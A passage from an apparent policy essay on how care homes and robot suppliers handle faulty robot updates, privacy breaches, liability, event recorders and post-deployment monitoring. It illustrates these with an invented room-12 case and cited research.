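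The usual remedy for a bad update is rollback, which means returning to the previous version. Rollback is quick, but if the update overwrote the home's settings, the old software may read the wrong ones. If the update closed a security hole, rollback reopens it. Rollback also requires someone to notice the fault, and by then the fault may have hurt somebody.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compares rollback with a check before release. The researchers inserted faulty versions of a robot's skills, twelve times under each arrangement. Without the check, the faults reduced the robot's performance score by 14.5 percent on average. With the check, the score did not measurably fall. Rollback could act only after performance had dropped, and it was unreliable when the drop was close to the fixed size that triggered it. It could likewise miss an update that made a fall detector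 slightly worse.

In a staged release, the supplier sends the update to a few robots first and waits before sending it to the rest. A supplier with 200 robots might start with five, wait two days, then move on to 50. If each robot handles four calls a day and a fault affects one call in a hundred, the five robots handle 40 calls in two days and have a 33 percent chance of revealing the fault. The 50 robots handle 400 calls in the same time and have a 98 percent chance. Both figures assume that whoever sees the faulty call reports it.

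Releasing an update in stages protects most homes, but the first to receive it are exposed to any faults. So the supplier should first test the update in its own building, then choose early homes that have agreed to take part and can try it in empty rooms. Urgent security fixes leave less time for this, because attackers can study a fix to find the hole it closes. The home can then disconnect the robot until someone has tested the update.

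### The condition for going back to work

The home should write down the conditions for the robot's return before staff get tired of doing its work themselves. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, offers one model. It would give permission to one robot for one kind of task at one site, so a robot with a good record in a warehouse would still have to qualify separately for work in a care home. A near miss would automatically suspend the permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person would revoke it. In a care home, that covers almost every injury to a resident.

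To qualify for more autonomy, a care-home robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in 400 hours, and no unresolved serious incidents. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these numbers. A robot that needed help once every 100 hours on average, four times the limit, would still have about a 9 percent chance of passing. A robot that works three hours a day would need more than four months of supervised work to complete the trial.

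A single home will usually do better with a test designed around the fault. If an update scrambled the room list, staff can install another update and check every room. If the robot hit a walking frame, they can put one in its path from several directions and in poor light. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues say recovering from faults should not require technical expertise. These tests should not require it either, since the carers who run them know where residents leave their frames.

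The written condition should state what has changed, which tests the robot must pass, what limits apply in its first weeks back and what would take it out of use again. The person who is responsible for the home's risk register should sign it, because the supplier can certify that its software works as intended but not that the night shift knows how to end a call.

### Recordings that have left the home

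The first step in putting a data failure right is to stop the flow of data. Switching off the camera may not be enough, because the robot may still be uploading stored images and other people may still be logged in. The home should disconnect the robot from the network and ask the supplier to block remote access to its account, while preserving the records that show what happened.

The home then has to trace every copy. A video call may leave images on the robot, on the supplier's servers, with a company that hosts those servers, and on the caller's phone, which may automatically copy pictures to an online account. Under the GDPR, a resident can often require the organisations holding her data to delete it, and they must normally pass her request on to anyone they shared the data with.

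Fortune (2026) reports that users of ElliQ, a talking companion robot for older people, can ask it to forget details or ask the company to delete their data. But the robot's agreement doesn't prove that the data is gone, and the user can't see what remains in a backup. A home should ask the supplier for a list of the copies it found, the date it deleted each one, the date the last backup will expire, and the name of the person who checked.

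Deleting the recording too quickly can harm the resident, because it may be her best evidence. The GDPR lets her ask an organisation to keep data she needs for a legal claim but stop using it for other purposes. The supplier can then lock the file so that only a named person can open it.

Some consequences can't be undone. The home can ask a caller to delete a screenshot but can't search her phone, and nobody can make her forget what she saw. If the supplier has already used the images to train its software, deleting them doesn't remove their effect on the software. The home should tell the resident this plainly, since "we have deleted everything" may be true only of the supplier's files.

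### What the resident is owed

An injured resident needs a medical examination, and someone should ask again a few days later how she feels, because fear can appear late. A resident who now dresses in the bathroom or refuses to leave her room may be reacting to the robot even if she never mentions it.

She also needs an honest account of what happened. In England this is a legal duty, the duty of candour. Under the Care Quality Commission's guidance, *Regulation 20* (2022), care providers must always be open with the people in their care. They must take further steps when something unintended or unexpected causes serious harm, such as pain or psychological harm that lasts, or is likely to last, at least 28 days. In one of the guidance's examples, a care home resident broke his arm getting out of a bath because the manager hadn't passed on a therapist's advice. The further steps are required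 even if no one was at fault, but not after a near miss.

When the stricter duty applies, someone from the home must tell the resident in person as soon as reasonably practicable and support her. A written account follows, with an apology and the results of any enquiries. If she lacks the capacity to decide, the account goes to someone who can lawfully act for her, according to the law firm Boyes Turner. The Commission stresses that an apology is not an admission of liability. This matters because a manager may otherwise let a cautious insurer decide what to say.

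The duty seems to work poorly in practice. *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024), from England's health department (DHSC), covers 261 responses. Only 23 percent of respondents said that providers complied correctly when a serious incident occurred, including 39 percent of health and care professionals, 4 percent of patients and service users, and no family members. Some respondents complained of impersonal template letters. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and few examples came from social care. The House of Commons passed a wider duty of candour for public officials in July 2026 and sent it to the Lords, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026). Better compliance in care homes will also depend on training and on managers who support staff who speak up.

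A resident with dementia needs a way to complain that doesn't depend on remembering dates or filling in a form. Staff can treat her behaviour as a complaint, for example if she throws a blanket over the robot or shouts when it comes in. Anyone who notices should be able to report it for her. A carer she trusts can show her a picture of the robot and ask about it on several days, because her answer on one morning may not reflect how she usually feels. Someone other than the manager who leased the robot should then decide what to do.

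It is harder to decide how often to repeat the account to her. If she keeps forgetting it, each retelling may upset her again, but hiding it would take away her chance to object. One compromise is to tell her once with someone she trusts present, answer honestly whenever she asks, and keep a written account that she or her representative can read.

In the United States, nursing homes in the Medicare or Medicaid programmes must let residents complain without reprisal. They must appoint a grievance official, and a resident can obtain a written decision on her complaint. Each state also has a long-term care ombudsman, whose staff and volunteers take up complaints for residents of nursing homes and assisted living facilities. The ombudsman can investigate and negotiate but generally can't fine a facility or order it to remove a robot.

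A resident should be able to refuse the robot without losing care. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as part of privacy. To honor a refusal, the home has to keep enough staff to do the task another way. In the earlier example of a night with hourly checks, each resident who refused the monitoring robot would need eight one-minute visits, so ten refusals would take 80 minutes of staff time. A resident can keep a delivery robot out of her room but not out of a shared corridor.

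### Compensation and recall

EU rules on compensation become stronger for robots placed on the market from 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it was not careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the needs of its intended users. A robot for care homes therefore has to be safe around people who can't move out of its way. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a fall detector is, courts must also consider whether it failed to prevent it.

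The directive also addresses the problem that the companies hold the logs. A resident who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. It makes the same presumption after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can still rebut each presumption.

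These rules matter most for bad updates. A manufacturer that controls the updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect came from an update after the sale or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Robots already on the market stay under the older directive of 1985, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the product entered circulation. Two residents hurt by the same update could therefore have very different claims, depending on when each robot went on sale.

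Member states have to write the new directive into national law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data. It does not list exposure on a stranger's screen, but a resident can claim for that under the GDPR, which compensates people for distress as well as financial loss. She has to show that the breach harmed her, but the EU's highest court has ruled that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

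If understaffing contributed to the injury, a claim against the home usually depends on national negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament remains divided over bringing the rules back.

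Compensation leaves a dangerous robot in use, so a recall may also be needed. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), a company recalling a consumer product must normally offer a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. Its recall notice must tell people to stop using the product and must not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Only consumers, meaning individuals acting outside their trade or profession, are entitled to these remedies. A resident who bought her own companion robot could claim one, but a care home that bought the same model would have to rely on its contract.

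### Who can repair what

The home often can't change the robot's software and the supplier can't change the home's rota, so each has a reason to see the other's part as the real cause of a failure. If a robot stops in the corridor at supper, the supplier may tell the home to clear away its trolleys. The home may reply that a robot for care homes should cope with trolleys, and both may be right.

It helps to separate the temporary measure from the lasting repair. Suppose a monitoring robot starts missing falls and the supplier needs six weeks to correct it. Meanwhile, the home can bring back one nightly round of its 60 rooms, which takes an hour a night, or 42 hours over the six weeks. Only the home can do this work, but the fault is the supplier's, so the contract should make the supplier pay for the work. Otherwise the home pays for the delay and the supplier has less reason to hurry.

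Some homes might prefer to repair the software themselves or hire someone local, which could be quicker, but a bad repair might disable a safety control that nobody in the home understands. Under the new liability directive, whoever substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. A more workable arrangement would let the home restrict the robot at any time in ways the supplier has confirmed are safe, such as lowering its speed, closing rooms to it or shutting its camera. The home would need the supplier's agreement to loosen a restriction.

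The resident shouldn't have to wait for the manufacturer and the care home to agree. Under the directive, a manufacturer liable for a defect owes her the same amount even if the home also contributed to the injury. It can try to recover part of the money from the home afterwards, if national law allows.

### When the supplier closes or ends support

A robot can stop working when its supplier goes out of business. Embodied, the American company behind Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. It expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie needed a constant connection to Embodied's servers, which the company could no longer afford to run after an expected funding round fell through, according to Gizmodo. Only customers who had bought a Moxie in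 the previous 30 days would get refunds, according to the Latin Times.

Moxie was for children aged 5 to 10, but a care home resident who talks to a companion robot every evening could lose it just as suddenly. Staff would have to explain why the robot had gone silent, perhaps many times to someone with dementia. With a few weeks' notice, staff could shorten the sessions gradually and have a person visit at the same hour.

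Before buying a robot, a care home should ask which functions would still work if the supplier's servers shut down. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that core functions keep working when the network fails and that the system show which services are unavailable. A delivery robot built this way could carry linen for some time after its supplier closed. However, the home should keep it off the network once security updates end, and stop using it when its brakes or sensors need replacing and no spare parts are available.

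The home also needs to know what will happen to residents' data, since a company in liquidation may have nobody left to answer a deletion request. The contract can require the supplier to delete data regularly while it is still solvent. Legal rights are less help once the supplier is insolvent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured resident may be able to claim from the importer under the new directive. If everyone liable is insolvent, member states may compensate her through a public or industry scheme, but they don't have to.

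### Room 12, continued

In the invented case, the supplier finds that its update replaced each home's settings with the copy saved at installation, and residents have moved rooms since then. Rolling back the update would leave the old room list in place and reopen a security hole, so the robot stays in the locked office while the supplier writes a correction. After any update, robots with the new version reject all calls until staff have confirmed the room list, and the stop button now ends the call as well.

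The home makes its own changes. It sets the robot to wait outside bedrooms until someone invites it in, and it allows updates only on weekday mornings, when the deputy manager can check the settings. Each carer practises ending a call. On the mornings of days 12 and 13, two carers test all 40 bedrooms. One rings each room twice from the office, and the other stands inside, accepting one call and ignoring the other. At three minutes a call, the tests take four hours in total.

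The robot passes 79 of the 80 tests. It fails in room 31, where the camera comes on for a second before the carer accepts. The return condition requires all 80, so the robot goes back to the office and the supplier makes another correction. By day 23 it has passed every test and returns for daytime calls only, on the condition that one more wrong room would take it out of use again.

The supplier has meanwhile found still pictures from both bedroom calls on a server it uses to check video quality. The man in room 9 wants his deleted. Once the data protection authority confirms that it doesn't need them, the supplier deletes them and sends a list of the files. Its last backup expires 30 days later. The woman in room 12 asks the supplier to lock hers until she decides whether to make a claim.

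Her wrist heals in ten days. The manager gives her a written account and an apology, and the supplier adds its own. After four weeks she still gets dressed in the bathroom with the door locked, and the sound of wheels in the corridor frightens her. Her doctor arranges counselling. She refuses to have the robot in her room again, so the home records this in her care plan and a carer brings her a tablet when her son calls.

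The robot went on sale before December 2026, so the supplier could argue that the old directive doesn't make it liable for a defect that arose later. Her data protection claim doesn't depend on the sale date. The home and the supplier settle that claim together in the tenth week, and she then has the pictures deleted. Since the first day, the man in room 9 had been asking when he could use the robot to talk to his brother again. He is using it now, and the carer she trusts still asks her every week how she feels about hearing it go past.

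## Can incidents be recorded without watching residents?

In the invented case, the supplier traced the fault in room 12 to an old room list and found the second breach in the robot's call records, without needing pictures of either resident. A missed fall is harder to investigate. To learn why a monitoring robot failed to recognise a woman lying beside her bed, an engineer needs to know what its sensors picked up, and that record may show her undressed, confused or dying. Without a record, the robot may miss the next fall for the same reason, but keeping everything means having a camera record every resident in her bedroom in case something goes wrong.

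### What an event recorder keeps

An event recorder is a device or log that stores what a robot sensed, decided and did, for use after an incident. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators need one to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots that lack one. Winfield adds in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require them.

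*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what the recorder should keep on a robot such as Pepper, including sampled camera images and sound, motor commands, joint positions, and the robot's speech, battery level, network connection, location and main decisions. Ideally, the recorder would keep both the sound of a spoken command and the text the robot understood. If a resident asks for her "walker" and the robot brings water, comparing the two would show whether it misheard her.

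A later draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), specifies that data should flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. It suggests logging movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and commands as they occur. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels a metre in two seconds, so a brief collision could fall between two records.

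The draft makes recording camera images and sound optional, and sets no rules on who may open the records or how long to keep them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already listed the privacy of this data as a subject for research. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020), Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues expected to record video and voices, but asked how much of people's interaction with a robot must be recorded for an investigation. They planned to study this by staging an accident.

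### What the log could and could not settle

*Robot Accident Investigation* first works through a fictional accident. Rose, an older woman in a retirement complex, falls in her kitchen, and her robot does not call for help. A neighbour finds her, and a paramedic notices the robot wandering about. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedic, the manager and a cleaner, and examine the robot's log for the previous 24 hours.

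The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's fall sensors, and that its own sensors were giving faulty readings. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The fall is missing from the log because the robot never detected it. Rose tells the investigators that she slipped while standing on a chair. The cleaner reports wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, which probably damaged its sensors. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. The log and the testimony are both fictional, so the example illustrates the paper's method but does not test it.

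The team later staged the accident in Bristol with a real Pepper. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot that April in which five colleagues played the injured person, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager. Only the injured person knew the whole plot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the log. They correctly worked out the robot's role, although some testimony was unreliable. Two investigators also succeeded in the full exercise in July, according to RoboTIPS (2025), the British research project behind this work. Neither account explains which conclusions depended on the log, so the exercises don't show how well the investigators would have done without it.

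In a third exercise, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing powered arm supports. Paul argues with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then works alone, and a box falls on him. The recorder logged 12 values once a second. All 12 dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, and the investigators correctly concluded that the arm supports had lost power.

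The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had prevented it from recording the muscle-sensor readings. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the log unambiguous evidence of a power failure, yet they also recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal, because a log full of zeros could mean that the recorder itself had failed.

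If a care home resident falls beside a delivery robot, a record of the robot's wheel movements can show that it was moving, but may not show whether it hit her or she stumbled into it. A camera image might show which happened.

The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted a tool to replay it. In hindsight, they would have examined the data before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, likewise argue that a recorder makes robots safer only as part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. Investigators may be especially likely to trust the log too much in a care home, where the only witness may be a resident with dementia and nobody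 can contradict it.

### The Garmi recorder

Researchers in Munich have built a recorder for Garmi, a humanoid care robot under development at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, 2023) bases the recorder's requirements on interviews, fieldwork, and ethical and legal analysis. The recorder logs interactions and displays them so that people without technical training can follow what happened. The investigators of Paul's accident wanted this kind of tool.

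The system shows the forces between the robot and the person in a virtual scene, according to *The Responsible Robotics & AI consortium project will come to an end*, an interview from MIRMI, the robotics institute involved. The team first applied the system to rehabilitation and avoided calling it a "black box" because that name suggests something nobody can see into. TUM's *Robotics in nursing care* says the virtual scene is anonymised.

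bidt's *RESPONSIBLE ROBOTICS (RR-AI)*, a page from the institute that funded the project, lists four principles. The robot should collect only necessary data, keep it secure, represent its own behaviour accurately, and display the data so that users can decide how to use the robot. The team proposed protecting the records with encryption, hashing and signing. Encryption makes a record unreadable without a key. Hashing computes a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and a digital signature shows whose key approved it. But if the supplier controls the signing key, it could alter a record and sign it again. A home can guard against this by receiving a copy of each fingerprint when the robot makes the record.

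The virtual scene hides a resident's face and body, but staff who know who had therapy at ten o'clock will still recognize her. If the people holding the record can reasonably identify her, the record remains personal data under the GDPR. A replay based on the robot's interpretation can also repeat the robot's mistakes. For example, if the robot mistook a resident on the floor for a heap of bedding, the replay may show bedding instead of the resident.

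TUM says the system records every interaction, which is in tension with collecting only necessary data. Full recording is easier to justify during a half-hour rehabilitation session, where someone can explain it beforehand, than during a robot's all-night patrol of bedrooms.

### What to keep, and what each choice rules out

The least intrusive log contains event summaries instead of images. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend storing summaries, and using blurred or abstracted views when nobody needs the detail. A summary such as "07:05, room 9, camera on, call not accepted" is enough to investigate a wrong room, a failed delivery or a camera that came on too early. Summaries don't explain why the robot failed to see someone, because an entry like "02:00, room 31, no fall detected" doesn't record what the sensors picked up. Depth images, which record shapes and distances, could help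 an engineer find the cause while revealing less than video, but they can still show a person using the toilet.

A rolling buffer keeps detailed data briefly, then overwrites it unless a trigger makes the robot save it. *Definition of data recording feature for Autoware.Auto*, an online discussion about self-driving vehicles, considers saving the period from 30 seconds before a trigger to 10 seconds after it. It also cites a British document that suggests at least ten records a second. At ten records a second, a slow delivery robot would make a record every five centimetres. The triggers could include a bump, a protective stop, or a carer pressing the stop button.

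A short buffer makes it impossible to investigate a failure the robot does not detect. If a resident falls at 1 a.m., the robot misses it and a carer finds her at 6 a.m., a 30-second buffer will contain only the carer's arrival. The home would need at least five hours of data. The example images in the 2022 draft are about 300 kilobytes each, so one every ten seconds would take up about 2.7 gigabytes a day. An ordinary memory card could hold more than a week of these images, so storage does not set a practical limit and someone has to decide how much the robot may keep. One compromise is an encrypted buffer that lasts through the night and erases itself after the morning round, unless whoever finds a problem presses "save".

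Keeping the record on the robot stops the supplier's staff from browsing it and protects it if someone breaks into the supplier's servers. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a prototype that logs to a memory card in a small separate computer. But the only copy could be lost to a fire, a theft or a failed card. The supplier also can't compare a fault across fifty homes if every record stays on the robot. The robot could send the supplier technical summaries and keep the images in the home.

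Separate keys can stop either the home or the supplier from opening the images alone. A presentation at the robotics conference ROSCon (2019) proposes a recorder with separate owner, custodian and reporter roles, and access rights that the system can enforce. *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes how the same recorder uses a blockchain, a chain of linked entries, to make later changes to the log detectable.

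A simple way to split a key is to treat it as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The home gets one point on the line and the supplier gets another. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, while one point gives no information about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. But with only two points, neither party can investigate if the other refuses, and the record stays locked permanently if the supplier closes and its point is lost. If an independent residents' advocate holds a third point on the same line, any two of the three parties can open the record.

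Every retention period also rules out some investigations. If the robot deletes everything after a week, its log can't help explain a bruise that a resident first connects with the robot after two weeks. Under the EU's new product liability directive, an injured resident generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Keeping bedroom images of everyone for three years in case one person sues would be disproportionate. A home might instead keep unsaved images for a day, event summaries for six months, and saved incidents until the investigation and any claim are over. It would lose the images of any incident that nobody noticed within a day.

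### What the law requires robots to log

EU law will require some logging from January 2027, but it mostly concerns software and decisions.

| Law | What the system must be able to log | How long | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, control systems in general | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
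| AI Act, high-risk systems outside machinery | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation also requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Read broadly, this would cover an update that turns on image storage, although the surrounding rules concern safety. The logs in the first two rows exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The regulation gives neither the home nor an injured resident a right to see these logs.

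Under the AI Act, the supplier and the home must each keep the logs they control. For machinery, the delegated acts are due to restore only the supplier's duty.

The EU's Data Act may also help the home get the data. Since September 2025, it has generally entitled a company that owns or leases a connected product to the data the product generates, if the supplier can readily obtain it. The Act exempts most small manufacturers and does not require a robot to record anything.

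None of these duties expressly requires bedroom video. Under the GDPR, a home or supplier must have a specific purpose for personal data, collect only the data required for that purpose and delete them when it no longer needs them. A supplier's duty to log software versions therefore does not justify storing images of residents. A recording of someone's fall or confusion will usually count as health data, which requires an additional legal ground. The GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before recording starts if the risk to people is likely to be high, as it is with a camera that monitors vulnerable residents. The home could use the assessment to explain why summaries or depth images would not be enough.

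### Residents who cannot consent, and everyone else in the picture

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if a person understands what she is agreeing to, has a real choice and can withdraw her consent later. A resident who fears losing her place in the home may not feel free to refuse, and a resident with dementia may not understand that the robot stores what it records.

National law determines who can decide for a resident who lacks capacity. In England, the Mental Capacity Act requires staff to presume that a resident can make a decision, help her to make it and, if she can't, act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and whether something less restrictive would work. Even a daughter needs legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney, to consent for her mother. Capacity depends on the decision, so a resident who can't follow an explanation of encrypted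 buffers may still be able to say that she doesn't want a camera in her bedroom.

A care home may have a legal ground other than consent for recording a resident, but it should still find out what she would want. Staff can ask when she moves in, while she may still be able to explain, and write her answer in her care plan. If she objects, then or later, the home may never learn why the robot missed a fall, so it should offer her another safeguard, such as a pressure mat or extra visits.

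Visitors and staff appear in the recordings too, and one resident's consent doesn't cover her roommate. A home can't get signed consent from everyone who walks down a corridor, so it would normally have to show that its interest in safety outweighs the intrusion, tell people about the recording and consider their objections. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend visible indicators of what the robot senses and who can access the data. A light on the robot can show that it is recording, and a notice at the entrance can explain who may see the images.

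In some situations, the home should accept having no recording. When a resident is dying and her family is at the bedside, the robot can stay outside. If a task requires it to enter, it can log its movements with the camera shutter closed. An investigator would then have to rely on the people in the room for anything missing from the movement log.

### When managers read the log

A log that protects a carer from unfair blame can also show how fast she works. Suppose the robot sends an alert at 2:14 a.m. and a carer answers it at 2:31. The log records the 17-minute delay but not that she was turning another resident in bed. After a few months, a manager could use the same data to rank every carer on the night shift by response time.

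*The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) argues that people judge a robot partly by who deployed it, so a worker who distrusts her employer's motives may also distrust the robot. It describes an experiment in which university staff and students used a robot arm to retrieve bolts from tubes. The participants raised few concerns about their data, and the results had no bearing on their jobs. By contrast, a carer whose manager can read the robot's log may expect it to count against her, which would give her a reason to avoid the robot or to hesitate before pressing stop.

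Aviation offers a partial model. *Robot Accident Investigation* explains that investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines also commonly keep their safety teams separate from line management. A care home could likewise ban the use of safety records for discipline, except in cases of deliberate harm. It should not ban their use in legal claims, because the log may be an injured resident's best evidence.

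The law gives staff some protection. Under the GDPR, an employer that collects data to investigate accidents can't simply reuse it to appraise staff. It also can't usually rely on their consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

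Technical measures help staff less. The log can replace names with codes, but if only two carers work at night, anyone with the rota can work out who "carer 2" is. The home therefore needs a written agreement with its staff on who may open the log and for what purpose. The agreement should let staff representatives see who has opened the log, and let a carer see any record about her before anyone questions her about it.

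## Does review after deployment change anything?

Records of a robot's faults can prevent the next accident only if someone with the power to act reads them. Post-deployment monitoring is the planned collection of data on how a robot performs in daily use. In institutional review, a body that can change, suspend or end the robot's use examines that data at regular intervals. ISO 31101 requires the care provider to hold a management review of this kind, but a care home could hold one every quarter without making any changes to the robot.

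### Measures and thresholds

A home that collects everything its robot can log will have far too much to read, so it should begin with a few measures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose a core set for care robots: near misses, false alarms per resident per day, how long the robot takes to recover from faults, changes in staff workload, and how often people mute, pause or opt out of the robot. They want teams to use the same measures from the first trial to long-term use, so results stay comparable. They also recommend tracking daily use over months, because interest in a robot often fades after the first weeks.

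They do not give a figure at which a home should act. The table shows how the 60-bed home from the night-shift example might decide when to act, for a robot that watches for falls and carries drinks. The numbers are invented starting points, which the home would adjust after a few months.

| Measure | Definition | Threshold | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Robot touches someone, enters the wrong room or stops within 30 cm of a person, without injury | 5 in a month, or any wrong bedroom | Deputy manager, weekly |
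| False alarms | Alerts where the carer finds nobody in need, per resident per day | 0.1, averaged over a week | Night shift lead, weekly |
| Recovery time | Minutes from the fault until the robot resumes its task | More than 30 minutes, twice in a week | Deputy manager, weekly |
| Staff workload | Minutes per shift spent on the robot, from a one-week diary | More than the robot saves | Manager, quarterly |
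| Mute, pause, opt-out | Each time a resident or carer uses one of these controls | Same resident three times in a week | A carer who knows the resident, weekly |

Each definition has to be exact. If recovery time is measured from when a carer presses the reset button, a robot that blocked a fire door for 40 minutes will appear to have recovered in seconds.

The threshold allows six false alarms a night in a home with 60 residents, or 0.1 per resident. The robot that wrongly flagged 2 percent of its checks produced 9.6 a night, or 0.16 per resident, which exceeds the threshold. At 1 percent, it would produce 0.08 per resident and fall below it. Making the robot less sensitive would also keep it below the threshold, but it could then miss real falls, so the home should regularly test whether it still detects a staff member lying on the floor.

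A high mute count does not necessarily indicate a fault. A resident who mutes the robot every evening at eight may want quiet, and the home can change the robot's schedule. If she mutes it whenever it enters the room, someone should ask her whether she wants it there at all.

The near-miss threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose that near misses happen independently and average two a month. The probability of exactly *k* in a month is then 2^*k* e^(−2)/*k*!, so about 5 percent of months would have five or more. A threshold of five would therefore produce a false trigger roughly once every 19 months. If the true rate doubled to four a month, 37 percent of months would reach the threshold, and the home would take 2.7 months on average to notice. A threshold of six would cut false triggers to about one every five years but lengthen that wait to nearly five months. A robot going to the wrong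 bedroom is serious enough that the home should act the first time it happens.

The home should also write down what staff will do when a measure crosses its threshold. For example, after five near misses, staff might take the robot off the evening round until the deputy manager and the supplier have reviewed the logs together.

### Faults and recovery in the STRANDS project

Some of the best figures on faults and recovery come from STRANDS, a European research project that tested mobile robots in 2014 and 2015. One robot worked in Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a long-term care hospital in Vienna, where it guided visitors, displayed the menu and the news, and accompanied walking groups for residents with dementia. The project also tested security robots in offices. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports 104 days of operation and 116 kilometres of travel across both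 settings.

The team measured how long a robot ran before it failed beyond recovery or needed an expert. Because an idle robot can run for weeks, it also measured the share of permitted time the robot spent on tasks. In Vienna in 2014, the robot made 18 runs averaging 28 hours and spent 38.8 percent of its permitted time on tasks. In 2015 it made five runs averaging five and a half days, and the share rose to 53.5 percent.

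Expert help was still necessary. Of the seven runs across the two settings in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the team's own software and four because of other software or hardware faults. The remaining run ended when a decorator switched the robot off.

The robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation problems that year, or about one for every 30 metres they travelled. Hawes and colleagues counted 900 of these (39 percent) as successful, meaning that no further failure followed within a minute or a metre. A carer who saw a robot get past a chair on its third try would probably report one incident, but the log would contain three attempts, two of them failures.

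A single bad episode can also distort a success rate. *Sobi* (2021) describes a 16-day test of another service robot, using a similar definition of success. One type of recovery worked only 62.5 percent of the time, mainly because the robot restarted part of its software ten times in less than three minutes.

Separate counts for each kind of fault are more useful than the total. When a STRANDS robot's bumper touched something, a cut-off stopped the motors and the robot asked people nearby to push it clear, which worked in 177 of 325 attempts. When the robot could find no path, it waited, reversed or asked for help, which worked in 707 of 1,700 attempts. When it got stuck on carpet, it drove its motors harder, which worked in only 16 of 263 attempts. A monthly review would soon have identified the carpet problem, and a home could fix it without an engineer by taking the carpet up or keeping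 the robot off it.

The robots' software also used the logs to plan routes, favouring stretches where the robot had got through quickly. This can reduce failures, but a care home would need to check which places the robot had begun to avoid. If it stops using a difficult corridor, it will record fewer failures, but residents at the far end will be left waiting for their drinks.

Logs alone would not have revealed some of the problems in Vienna, where the robot joined the walking groups twice a week for a month. *Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) compares reports from therapists and other staff with the system logs. The team traced one complaint to a power failure in a computer they had added to the robot. In other cases the robot stood still for a long time and then carried on, and therapists found a stuck robot more of a burden than a help. The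 navigation software had not failed, but it treated most obstacles as stationary, and people in a care home move about.

Staff also described the robot as threatening when it came too close to people. Engineers usually consider navigation safe if the robot doesn't hit anyone, so a log built to their standard would record no problem. A review body that reads only the log would not learn that residents were frightened.

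### How many hours without an injury are enough?

A home can learn from its own near misses because they are fairly frequent. Injuries should be much rarer, and a home that has had none can easily conclude too much from that.

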